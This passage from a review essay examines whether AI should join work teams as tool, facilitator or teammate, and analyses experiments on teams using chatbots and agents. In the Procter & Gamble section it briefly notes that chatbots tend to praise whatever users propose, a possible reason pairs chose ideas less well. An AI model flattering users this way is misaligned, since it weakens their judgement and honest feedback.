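The next premise is that software is suited to facilitation. Following a fast discussion and remembering who has said what is tiring for a human facilitator but easy for a computer. In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that computers obviously could not perform a facilitator's key functions, which they listed as observing, attending, staying aware of feelings, and intervening. Alsobay thinks software can now perform these functions well enough to be useful.

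Another argument for AI facilitators is that human ones are expensive. Alsobay looked up 316 American facilitators who advertise for hire and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, which few groups will pay for a routine meeting. Seeber and colleagues describe a related problem with the software that researchers developed from the 1980s onwards to support group meetings, with features such as anonymous comments and voting. The software could improve results, but organisations were slow to adopt it, mainly because it needed an expert facilitator and there weren't enough of them. Researchers then wrote facilitation scripts that ordinary staff could learn, but these only partly solved the shortage. If an AI can facilitate, it might solve the rest.

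Finally, an AI that doesn't offer an answer leaves the judgement to people and gives them less to rely on. Córdova and colleagues worry that groups with an AI will rely on it too much, stop engaging with the decision, or lose the variety of opinion that makes a group worth having.

#### Showing a group its own patterns

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, want the AI to give no instructions at all, not even a facilitator's request such as "Chloe, please share what you know". They worry that groups passively follow step-by-step advice and stop working out for themselves what a situation means.

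Zhao and colleagues base their alternative on group awareness tools, which come mostly from education. Such a tool collects data about how a group is working and displays it without commenting or telling the group what to do. In their main example, students rate their own knowledge of several topics, and the tool draws everyone's ratings on one radar chart, with an axis for each topic. The members can then see, for example, that two of them feel confident about a topic and a third doesn't. Zhao and colleagues expect the visible difference to bother people enough that they discuss it, an effect they call cognitive conflict.

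Older tools could only display numbers, such as ratings or message counts. A language model can also read the group's discussion and estimate how well the members understand each topic. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping the self-ratings as lines on the chart and showing the model's estimate as shading behind them. A dark background means the discussion supports the self-ratings, and a light background means it doesn't. Pointing the cursor at a light patch shows the model's estimate, its stated confidence, and the passages of discussion it relied on.

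Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe all rate their understanding of the job requirements as four out of five, but the background on that axis is almost white. They open the quotations and find that Ann has been describing a teaching post and Ben a research post. They might decide to go back to the job description, or they might remember that they settled the matter over lunch, in a conversation the model has no transcript of, and ignore the shading. In either case, the model flags something worth checking and the group decides what it means.

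Zhao and colleagues would use a language model only where interpretation is necessary and leave counting to ordinary software. They also want the model's interpretation in the background of the chart because they fear that groups will otherwise take it as a verdict. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Design of GenAI-Based Systems to Support Socially Shared Metacognition* (2026), they explain that groups need this support because people seldom plan, monitor and evaluate their joint thinking unless something prompts them to. They admit that nobody has yet tested whether their designs work. Because a group might find the chart distracting or never look at it, they suggest showing it at natural breaks in the work.

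#### Objections to the facilitator

Supporters of the teammate view can argue that a facilitator helps only with what the group already knows. In Steiner's equation, it can at most reduce losses to zero. If a software company is losing customers because a competitor has quietly cut its prices, and nobody in the room knows, better turn-taking won't reveal it. An AI that could look up the price but stays silent to remain neutral doesn't help the group. Supporters of the facilitator view can reply that groups given answers may stop producing their own, and that a dispute about meaning may have no answer to look up.

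People who prefer tools object that steering a discussion influences it even when the steering looks neutral. A summary leaves things out. Someone chose the topics on the radar chart, and someone decided that four quick agreements should be labeled a premature consensus. According to *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026), groups may fix on an interpretation too early if they treat an AI's structure for their discussion as authoritative. The paper also asks whether an AI that manages conflict should preserve a productive disagreement or smooth it over. That seems hard to answer without a view on the content of the disagreement.

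So the distinction between process and content is less clear than the definitions suggest. A devil's advocate message, for example, involves both, because it argues for an option in order to slow the group down. The design by Zhao and colleagues probably handles this problem better than a facilitator that writes messages, because the group can open the evidence behind each shaded patch and reject it. The problem remains in part, since a model still chooses which quotations to show.

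### The AI as a tool

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for decades that computers should extend what people can do and leave them in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts him with the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague. Shneiderman wants designers to make "a shift in language, imagery, and metaphors" away from colleagues and towards appliances that people control.

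In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman describes many experiments by the psychologist Clifford Nass showing that people respond socially to computers with human-like features. Designers concluded that computers should be human-like. Shneiderman calls this conclusion Nass's fallacy, because the experiments did not compare the human-like designs with good designs of another kind. People may be willing to chat with a machine and still work better with one that doesn't chat.

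Shneiderman thinks that designing computers to imitate people often wastes what computers are good at. One team designed a rescue robot to send its operators written descriptions of what its camera was picking up, as a human scout might do over the radio, although the operators could have watched the video. Shneiderman prefers what he calls supertools and tele-bots, machines that do a great deal automatically while a person directs them. With the da Vinci surgical robot, for example, a surgeon operates through small incisions that hands could not manage. Another example is the Bloomberg terminal, which fills several screens with financial data and lets users arrange it as they like. More than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for one.

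Shneiderman was writing mainly about robots, but his argument also applies to a language model in a team. Suppose the software company from earlier asks an AI to go through 4,000 messages from departing customers. As a teammate, the AI might post in the group chat that most people seem to have left because of the price. As a supertool, it would sort the messages by stated reason, date and price plan, and give everyone a table they could rearrange. The engineers could then check whether departures jumped after each outage, and the finance director could check whether the people complaining about price were the ones who cost the company money. The table takes longer to read than the chat message, but it lets three departments test their own explanations instead of receiving only one.

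Shneiderman (2021) also argues that people are the creative force in any collaboration with a computer, and rejects any suggestion that machines could replace human intelligence or creativity. That claim has held up poorly. He made it the year before ChatGPT appeared, and models now come up with ideas and solve problems that their users could not. He also says the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy people, but designers don't have to force a language model into a human style of conversation, because it learned from human writing. His point about the table still holds despite both objections, because it concerns what helps a group to think, whatever the machine can do.

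#### What a team player has to do

The teammate idea also creates expectations, as Nass himself came to recognize. Shneiderman quotes him and Victoria Groom as writing that "robots fail as teammates," because the label leads people to expect the machine to fill a human role and they react badly when it can't. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes that role in detail and identifies four things people must do to work together.

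Klein and colleagues say that team members first enter into a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, put their own short-term aims aside when necessary, clear up misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road, but he switches on his hazard lights to warn other drivers that they can no longer predict what he will do. Team members must also be predictable, so that others can plan around them, and directable, so that others can change what they are doing when priorities change. And they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander telephoned one of his staff anyway, because the display could not show him whether that officer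 had noticed. When an AI edits a shared document, team members likewise cannot tell from the document whether the others have noticed the change.

Most of the ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should recognize when a teammate is in trouble, make its intentions obvious, negotiate about goals, and limit the time and effort others spend coordinating with it. In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They imagined that an agent might one day belong to a team as a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and often missing nuance.

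The part about language is out of date. Current models handle nuance far better than a novice does, and some can detect who has gone quiet in a group conversation. Other requirements have little to do with language. Klein and colleagues noted that the more a machine adapts to its users, the harder it is for them to predict, and a model that composes a new reply to every situation is an extreme case. They predicted that a machine using fixed thresholds to decide when to speak would speak up too early or too late, and designers of group chat agents still struggle with both errors 22 years later. They also described aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the pilots. When it reaches its limits, it hands over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. An AI that fills gaps in a team's reasoning without saying so could leave the team just as unprepared for its mistakes.

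Shneiderman cites this paper to support the view of AI as a tool, but he reads it more pessimistically than Klein and colleagues, who offered the ten challenges as a blueprint as well as a warning. Three of those colleagues, Bradshaw, Feltovich and Hoffman, later worked with Johnson and others on *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, which is about designing machines around the ways people and machines depend on each other. A supporter of the teammate view can accept all ten challenges and treat them as design requirements.

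### Who answers for a decision

Shneiderman's remaining argument doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so better models won't answer it. Spelled out, it goes roughly as follows.

1. When a team's decision does harm, somebody must be able to answer for it, by explaining it, accepting blame and putting things right.
2. A computer can't do this. No legal system holds one liable, and punishing it would achieve nothing.
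3. People can fairly answer only for judgements that they made themselves or could have checked.
4. If an AI contributes judgements as a member of the team, some of what goes into the decision will be judgements that no person made or could have checked.

It follows that a team should use AI only in ways that leave each judgement with a person. Shneiderman defends part of this argument. He quotes Margaret Boden, who studied creativity and AI: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." He also notes that the US Air Force began calling its drones remotely piloted vehicles instead of unmanned autonomous vehicles, which makes it clearer that a pilot is responsible.

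Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) found it harder to justify decisions when they treated a language model as a teammate that shared in the reasoning, and they were unsure who was responsible for mistakes. Some delayed or avoided using systems that were technically good enough because they couldn't work out who would be accountable. But they were happy to treat the model as a partner in brainstorming, where the results are provisional and a person makes the final choice.

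One objection is that premise 3 is too strict, because managers already answer for a junior analyst's work without redoing the analysis, and an AI teammate could have a manager too. But the analyst can be asked what she did, and the risk to her career gives her a reason to be careful when nobody is looking. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) tries to make AI agents' work similarly open to question. It proposes that agents which change a company's software should keep logs, record where their information came from, give reasons for each change, and stop at set points for a person to approve the work. These measures weaken premise 4, because a person could have checked more of the AI's judgements. They work only if somebody does the checking, and the time that takes counts as a process loss.

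Blame may not disappear either, contrary to the tool view. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, about mistakes with moral consequences where it was unclear which member of a pair was responsible. People held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. The paper calls this a potentially positive side effect of putting AI into organisations. But in the last study, the scenario made it clear that the human had done nothing wrong. So someone is still held responsible for the AI's mistake, but possibly someone who could not have prevented it, which is the unfairness that premise 3 rules out. The studies also covered only pairs, and a group of five might spread the blame differently.

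*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) suggests a compromise based on how soldiers work with military dogs. A handler trusts the dog, cares for it and treats it as a partner, but is clearly in charge. The paper proposes that people likewise treat AI systems *as if* they were agents, while understanding that so far they are not. The AI's handler is responsible for it and in return gets a say in how it is retrained when it makes mistakes. A project team could adopt this by making one member responsible for whatever the AI contributes.

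Shneiderman would probably object to the "as if." He cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that human-like robots lead people to become attached to them, use them for the wrong things, and expect them to take responsibility. Research would have to test whether people can keep up the pretence without coming to believe it, and the answer may well differ between a trained handler and an office worker whose group chat now includes an AI.

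Responsibility is easier to assign under the facilitator view, since an AI that never recommends anything leaves fewer judgements for which nobody is responsible. But it can still be unclear. If the AI's summary omits the one fact that mattered, the group made the decision but relied on a record that none of its members wrote.

### Where the facts could decide

Experiments cannot settle how much it matters that a person can answer for every judgement, because that is a question of values. Much of the remaining disagreement between the three views is over five questions about what happens when people put an AI into a team.

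1. **Do teams with AI produce better work?** The teammate view needs the AI to add something to a team that the members wouldn't get by each using it alone. If one person with a chatbot does as well as a whole team with one, that looks more like a good tool.
2. **Does AI help groups pool what they know and decide correctly?** This is the central claim of the facilitator view. It would suffer if groups shared more facts under an AI facilitator and still chose wrongly, or if an AI that simply gave its opinion helped them more.
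3. **What does an AI participant do to the conversation among the people?** A facilitator is supposed to draw quiet members out. An AI of any kind might instead take up the time and attention that people would have given each other.
4. **How do groups interpret unclear material when an AI offers a reading?** On the teammate view, the AI's reading is one more perspective to argue with. Critics expect the group to settle on it too early.
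5. **What happens when an AI colleague stays in a workplace?** Over months, people might learn when to rely on it, or they might stop checking. It may also matter whether managers call it an employee or a piece of software.

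## Whether teams with AI produce better work

A product proposal or an advertisement has no right answer to check it against, unlike the choice in a hidden profile task. Researchers therefore compare teams by asking people who don't know which team made what to rate the work, or by putting it in front of customers. Two large experiments have done this, one at a consumer goods company and one with paid volunteers online. Both are often cited as showing that AI makes teams more productive, which is roughly true of one person working with an AI but much less clear for a team of several people.

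### The Procter & Gamble experiment

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 Procter & Gamble employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming, and could propose anything from a new product to a change in how shops sell an existing one. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and developed one into a full proposal. The company promised to show the best proposals to the heads of the units. Those with AI had an hour's training in writing prompts and used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July sessions.

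Experts with business and technology backgrounds then rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how. Each proposal received slightly more than three ratings on average. The quality column below gives the difference from people working alone without AI, in standard deviations of that group's scores. The last column gives the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth of all submissions.

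| Arm | Proposals | Quality | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The three other arms of the experiment all did significantly better than people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, which means that a typical proposal of theirs would beat about 64 percent of those by people working alone without it. In the experiment's best-known result, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it.

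A manager who already has a team wants to know whether giving it AI improves its work. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, with a p-value of 0.24. If AI made no difference to pairs, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. But the result doesn't show that AI is useless to pairs. The range implied by the p-value runs from a small loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.39, which would be larger than the gain from adding a second person. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that teams with AI performed best. They did have the highest average, but it was only 0.02 above that of individuals with AI.

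#### The best proposals

Companies often care more about a few outstanding ideas than about the average, and pairs with AI look more impressive by that measure. They had a 15 percent chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 5.8 percent for people alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that combining AI with teamwork may be particularly powerful when a firm wants exceptional work.

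About 19 of the 126 proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, against about 11 of 115 from pairs without AI (p = 0.19). The comparison with individuals using AI comes closer to the usual threshold of 0.05 but is still above it (p = 0.06). The researchers' preregistered plan focused on average quality and on whether AI blurred the line between professions. The top tenth became important to them later, so it is better to treat this result as a reason for another experiment.

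The firm could also have two employees work separately, each with AI. If each has a 7.7 percent chance of a top-tenth proposal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.923², or about 14.8 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for the pair with AI. For the same two salaries, the firm would get practically the same chance of an outstanding proposal, and a second proposal as well. This calculation assumes that the two people's results are independent and that the percentages, which are rather noisy, are accurate. It also assumes that somebody can tell which of the two proposals is the good one.

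#### Choosing among ideas

When participants chose among their own five ideas, pairs without AI picked the best one about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20 percent of the time.

The AI still helped overall. All five ideas tended to be better with AI, so the chosen idea was better even when it wasn't the best of the five. The gap in quality between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every arm, so the ideas weren't harder to tell apart with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that chatbots tend to praise whatever the user proposes, while a colleague would object. People may also understand an idea less deeply if they didn't come up with it. The researchers call the pairs' advantage small and note that participants may not have used the AI to choose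 at all. The experiment had no arm in which pairs generated ideas with AI and then closed the chat window before choosing, though it would be easy to test whether that helps.

#### Copied text

Many participants with AI submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences were at least 90 percent similar to the chatbot's. A smaller group kept none of the chatbot's sentences and presumably used it only to help them think. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, at around 900 words against 381 for people alone.

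The raters may simply have liked long, polished text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and rating among the proposals written without AI, but most of those were short, so this is weak evidence about how raters judge 900-word ones. Adjusting for typing errors didn't change the results much. The stronger evidence that raters weren't just rewarding length and polish is that the five initial ideas were already better with AI, before anybody had expanded one into a proposal. But the chatbot may have worded those ideas too, so some doubt remains.

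People who used AI were about nine percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect to place in the top tenth.

#### Expertise and mood

Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at either the technical or the commercial end, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute to one member dominating the other. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread around the middle, which they take as a sign that AI balances the two members' contributions.

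A less flattering explanation is that, if most of the sentences come from the same model, it may give everybody a similar mixture of technical and commercial points. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in an endnote that the proposals written with AI were closer to each other in meaning than those written without it. The blending of expertise and this similarity may be the same effect, which is welcome in a single proposal but not across a hundred.

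In the experiment, pairing employees who seldom worked on new products with equally inexperienced colleagues improved proposals by only 0.02 standard deviations, while giving them the chatbot improved proposals by 0.32. Where at least one member of a pair regularly developed products, working as a pair brought an improvement of 0.31 even without AI. It seems that a colleague helps if somebody in the pair knows the work, and the chatbot helps either way. These figures are rough because the less experienced group produced only 218 proposals, divided among four arms.

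Participants rated their own mood before and after the task. Compared with people working alone without AI, excitement, energy and enthusiasm rose by 0.46 standard deviations more for individuals with AI, 0.64 more for pairs with AI and 0.27 more for pairs without it. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell in both AI groups, by 0.23 or slightly more relative to people working alone without AI, and did not fall in pairs without AI. But the employees had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, so a workshop without any may have disappointed them. A day is also too short to know whether the excitement would last.

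### What makes the chatbot a teammate

The AI in this experiment was a shared assistant that responded only when somebody typed a prompt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a teammate because it took the place of a human one. They describe the four arms as a team that grows by one member at a time, from one person, to two people or a person and an AI, to two people and an AI. The first addition brought a large gain whether it was a person or an AI, and the next brought little, as usually happens when teams grow.

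They also try to estimate how much of the AI's benefit was the kind colleagues provide. AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 and pairs' work by 0.15. They reason that the 0.15, about 40 percent of 0.37, must come from help that even a pair lacks. The other 60 percent would then be help that a person working alone could have gotten from a colleague.

The researchers call the result indicative, and the 0.15 difference was not statistically significant. If the true value were zero, the colleague's share would be 100 percent, and if it were 0.37, the share would be zero. The data are consistent with both. The pattern is also not unique to teammates. A good reference book on shaving would help a marketing manager working alone more than one working with a razor engineer.

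This AI looks like a tool by the test that supporters of the tool view would apply, because one person using it did about as well as two people without it. But that result could be due to the study's setup. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the chatbot was not designed for groups. Most of the pairs had never worked together, participants were fairly inexperienced with AI, and only 38 percent of those who received the recommended prompts used them. A peer agent that followed the conversation might help a pair more, or it might get in the way.

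Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School, where several of the researchers work, and one researcher had been a paid consultant to the company. The blind ratings protect against the most obvious bias these ties could cause.

### One person with an agent against two people

Ju and Aral tested a more active AI, the Pairit agent, which could edit the shared work. In October 2024 they paid 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person had 40 minutes and one partner, either another participant or an agent running on GPT-4o. They were not told which, but 94.5 percent of those who had the agent worked it out. The participants submitted 11,024 advertisements, and the most successful could win $100.

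No team in this experiment included both several people and an AI. The experiment compares teams in which an AI agent replaced a colleague with teams in which nobody was replaced. It therefore shows how an agent compares with a second person, but it can't show how adding an agent affects an existing team.

#### What "per worker" means

People who worked with an agent made 50 percent more advertisements per worker than people who worked with each other, but pairs of a person and an agent were not more productive than pairs of people.

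| | Two people | One person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per pair | 7.62 | 5.78 |
| Advertisements per person | 3.85 | 5.78 |
| Paid minutes per advertisement | 10.5 | 6.9 |

Pairs of one person and an AI agent made 24 percent fewer advertisements than pairs of two people, but more per worker, because only one worker is counted. This is still a good result for an employer, since the paid time for each advertisement fell by a third. Two people who each had an agent would have made about 11.6 advertisements between them, against 7.6 for two people working together without agents.

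Ju and Aral acknowledge that nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show that the agent added anything. If a person alone would have made three advertisements in 40 minutes, the agent added 2.8 and a human partner added 4.6. If a person alone would have made six, the agent slightly reduced output. Whatever a person alone would have made, a human partner added 1.8 more advertisements than the agent did. To argue that the agent helped, Ju and Aral rely on earlier studies in which AI made individuals faster. Much of the 50 percent may come from not having to coordinate with another person.

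#### Better text, worse pictures, more sameness

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. They rated the text of advertisements made with the agent 0.32 points higher than that of advertisements made without it, and the pictures 0.14 points lower. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. Ju and Aral think the pictures were worse because GPT-4o had poor visual judgement, while two people can argue about a picture until they find one that both like. The agent generated its images with DALL-E 3, which was a year old at the time, so this weakness may not apply to newer systems.

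The advertisements made with the agent were also more alike. Ju and Aral used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then measured how far each advertisement's list was from the average list for its condition. This distance was 0.09 shorter with the agent, compared with a baseline of about 0.30.

At Procter & Gamble, AI made proposals more similar in meaning but did not narrow the range of quality among a team's five ideas. The similarity in meaning does not matter to a company that needs one decent advertisement, but it does matter to one that tests 50 advertisements to find an unexpected winner, because 50 variations on one theme are less likely to include such a winner than 50 different themes.

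#### How people worked with the agent

People paired with an AI agent wrote 56 percent more messages than people paired with a human, and a larger share of their messages were about the task. In human pairs, a larger share were social, such as apologies for a delay. People with an agent also made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text and left 58 percent of the writing to their partner, compared with the 50 percent that people in human pairs must average.

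Participants who left more of the writing to the agent produced better text, but fewer and more similar advertisements. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged. Friendly messages were associated with higher output in pairs of people but lower output in pairs with the agent, where people who stuck to the task made better advertisements.

These patterns don't establish Ju and Aral's conclusion that teams can escape AI's weaknesses by communicating in a way that suits it. People chose their own style, and those who write clear instructions may simply be better at making advertisements. Ju and Aral's analysis also shows that task-oriented teams with an agent were no more alike than other teams with an agent. It doesn't show that they were as varied as pairs of people, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that these teams showed no loss of diversity.

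#### The test with real customers

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds did equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report afterwards.

This null result is much more precise than the one at Procter & Gamble. Advertisements made with the agent had a click rate about 1 percent lower than those made by two people, and the data rule out a difference of much more than 6 percent in either direction. Ju and Aral do find that better text attracted more clicks, and estimate that the agent raised the click rate by about 1 percent through its effect on text. With a click rate of 0.14 percent, that is about one extra click for every 65,000 times an advertisement appears. For this client, the agent's advertisements performed about as well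 as those by two people and took a third less paid time. The test used only one or two advertisements from each participant, so it can't show whether the greater variety among human pairs would have produced a better top advertisement.

### Teams of three or more

In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) put 435 professionals and students into 122 teams of three to five. The teams wrote a series of articles about job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account running GPT-4, and some had an account for each member. Six online raters scored each piece of work from 1 to 10.

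Teams with AI did better, and this time the difference was significant. Teams sharing one account averaged 5.99 for quality and teams where each member had an account averaged 5.97, against 5.59 for teams without AI. The gain was modest, since having AI explained less than 4 percent of the variation in quality between teams. Giving everybody an account didn't raise the average further, but it made very good and very bad results more common, and those teams took slightly longer. Among them, the better teams tended to leave most of the prompting to one or two members. The teams chose this themselves, so good teams may simply have been quick to spot who was good at prompting.

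In a second experiment, 139 people did the same tasks alone with ChatGPT and scored 5.22, worse than the teams without AI. This seems to contradict the Procter & Gamble result, where one person with AI matched a pair. One reason might be that a team of four has more knowledge than a pair and more people to do the work. Another may be effort, since the people working alone finished much sooner. When Li and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the gap between individuals and teams without AI was no longer significant, while teams with AI remained ahead. But time spent is itself a result of working alone, and some people stop early because they have run out of ideas. The individuals were also in a separate experiment, and people were not randomly assigned to work alone or in a team, so the comparison between teams with and without AI is more reliable than any comparison with individuals.

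Other studies of groups are less encouraging. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), AI teammates with supportive or contrarian personalities took part in three-member groups on creative, ethical and analytical tasks. They generally made no difference to how much individual members improved, except on an analytical task, where members of groups with two people and one contrarian AI improved more than members of all-human groups. How a team uses AI may also matter. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) summarises a field experiment at the clothing company Gap Inc. that varied how 388 employees organised their use of AI. Documents tended to be worse when colleagues followed a set procedure for drafting them together in real time with AI.

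### What the reviews add

The best-known review in this field predates almost all of these experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

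The review became known for this second number, but its explanation of the number is more useful. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used one design for different tasks. At recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. In nearly all the experiments a person had the final say, and someone who is worse at the task than the AI is probably also worse at judging when to overrule it.

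The 2024 review found losses in tasks where people choose between fixed options. In tasks where they create something, it found a possible gain, with an effect size of 0.19, but this estimate rested on only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero. Many people took the possible gain as good news for generative AI.

When Vaccaro and colleagues repeated their analysis in October 2026 with generative AI, the losses persisted. AI again helped people most on tasks where it was stronger alone, which were mostly decisions. In creative work, people and AI performed more alike. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. This can happen if researchers publish small studies mainly when they succeed, so the average benefit may be overstated.

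Neither review compares teams by the number of people in them. The 2026 review also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, and it cites Ju and Aral's experiment as a preprint. So there is no pooled estimate for teams of several people with generative AI, and the evidence on them is a few experiments that measured different things.

### Whether an AI alone would now match these teams

None of the experiments with Procter & Gamble's staff, Ju and Aral's participants or Li and colleagues' teams tested AI working alone. That was reasonable in 2024, when few managers would have let GPT-4 write a product proposal unaided. Models have improved so much since then that this is now the most important missing comparison.

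*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compared 1,212 solutions to three open-ended problems. Pairs of AI agents beat pairs of people on all three. A single AI beat the human pairs on two and did about as well on the third, which was more socially complex. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), in which five people rated all the ideas, found a similar result. But the people in these comparisons worked without AI, so the results don't show whether two people with a current model do better than the model alone, which is what an employer needs to know.

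The amount of copied text at Procter & Gamble suggests that the people often added little to the final wording. AI also did much of a research team's work in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review. Agents running on GPT models screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers. An agent running on Claude then checked samples of that work. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions it checked, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked for those errors. People designed the method, wrote the criteria and checked some of the results.

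People can improve on what an AI does without them. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, starting from the recommendation of a conventional mathematical formula. A language model could adjust the recommendation first. When a person made the final decision after the model's adjustment, the result was about 10 percent better than that of the person without the model or the model without the person, whichever was better. The study paired the AI with one person rather than a team, and that person could see how earlier orders had turned out.

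The Procter & Gamble employees also knew things that no briefing contained. They had worked for the company for more than ten years on average and were solving problems from their own units. Someone in grooming, for example, might remember that retailers refused to stock a similar handle the company tried in 2015. An AI working alone would know this only if someone had written it down.

A model from late 2026, working alone from the same briefing, would probably write proposals that outside experts rate at least as highly as those from a pair with GPT-4. Experts who read a few pages can reward clear thinking and plausible ideas, and current models are very good at both. It is harder to guess whether the model would match a pair using that same model. The pair should do no worse, since they could submit the model's proposal unchanged, but the reviews show that people regularly make an AI's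 work worse by changing it.

### The experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would begin with the same kind of task, real problems from the participants' own work, and the same blind ratings. Before anyone is assigned to an arm, every participant would spend 20 minutes writing down what they know about the problem. The researchers would then randomly choose among these arms:

- one person without AI
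- two people without AI
- one person with AI
- two people working separately, each with AI, who afterwards choose one of their two proposals
- two people together with a shared assistant
- two people together with a peer agent that can speak and edit without being asked
- the AI alone, with only the official briefing
- the AI alone, with the briefing and the notes of two participants

The fourth arm uses the same number of paid hours as a pair with AI, so comparing the two would show whether the meeting is worth holding. The last two arms would separate the effect of what people know from the effect of what they do with it. If the AI did badly with the briefing but well with the notes, the firm would need its employees' knowledge but might not need them to write proposals.

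The main obstacle is sample size. With 115 and 126 pairs, the Procter & Gamble experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between pairs with and without AI. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.15 difference it found, researchers would need about 700 pairs in each arm, or 2,800 people for that one comparison. Ju and Aral recruited nearly that many online, but online volunteers don't have a decade of experience with the company's products. Several companies would probably have to run the same experiment and pool their results.

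The AI arms without people cost almost nothing and could run hundreds of times. That would also allow a fair test of homogenisation, by comparing a hundred proposals from the AI alone with a hundred from different pairs. A company that collects proposals from every team would want to know how many different ideas they contain, as well as how good the average one is. Ratings should not be the only outcome, since the raters and customers in Ju and Aral's experiment did not always notice the same things. The firm could also develop the top proposals from every arm and see after a year or two which ones sold.

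## Whether AI helps groups pool what they know and decide correctly

Three experiments have measured how many groups solve a hidden profile when a language model takes part, and their results seem to conflict.

| Experiment | Groups | What the AI knew | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zercher and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 81 teams choosing a pilot | Every fact | 28% | 68% |
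| The same experiment | | One member's share of the facts | 28% | 29% |
| Alsobay, GPT-4o | 281 groups of five choosing a host city | Only what people typed | 31% | 23% |
| Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 | 138 groups of three choosing a professor | What people typed, and who held which kinds of fact | 33% | 57% |

The oldest model, which had all the facts, produced the best result. GPT-5 helped groups even though it started with none of the facts, while GPT-4o in a similar position did not.

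### An AI with all the facts, or with a share of them

Zercher and colleagues put 215 students into teams in a laboratory, and each team acted as an airline's selection committee. The teams chose among four candidates for a pilot's job, each with ten attributes, such as concentrating well over long periods or being a know-all. Candidate Gamma had seven merits and three faults, and each of the others had four merits and six faults. Every member spent ten minutes memorising six attributes of each candidate, and the team then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Each student earned €12, plus €3 if the team chose Gamma.

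Of the 81 teams, 25 had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which held all 40 attributes and was open on a laptop that everyone could see. In the other 28, Alex replaced the third person and held only the attributes that person would have had. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

Seven of the 25 human teams chose Gamma (28 percent), barely more than if they had picked at random. Of the teams with the fully informed Alex, 19 of 28 chose Gamma (68 percent), compared with 8 of 28 teams with the partly informed Alex (29 percent).

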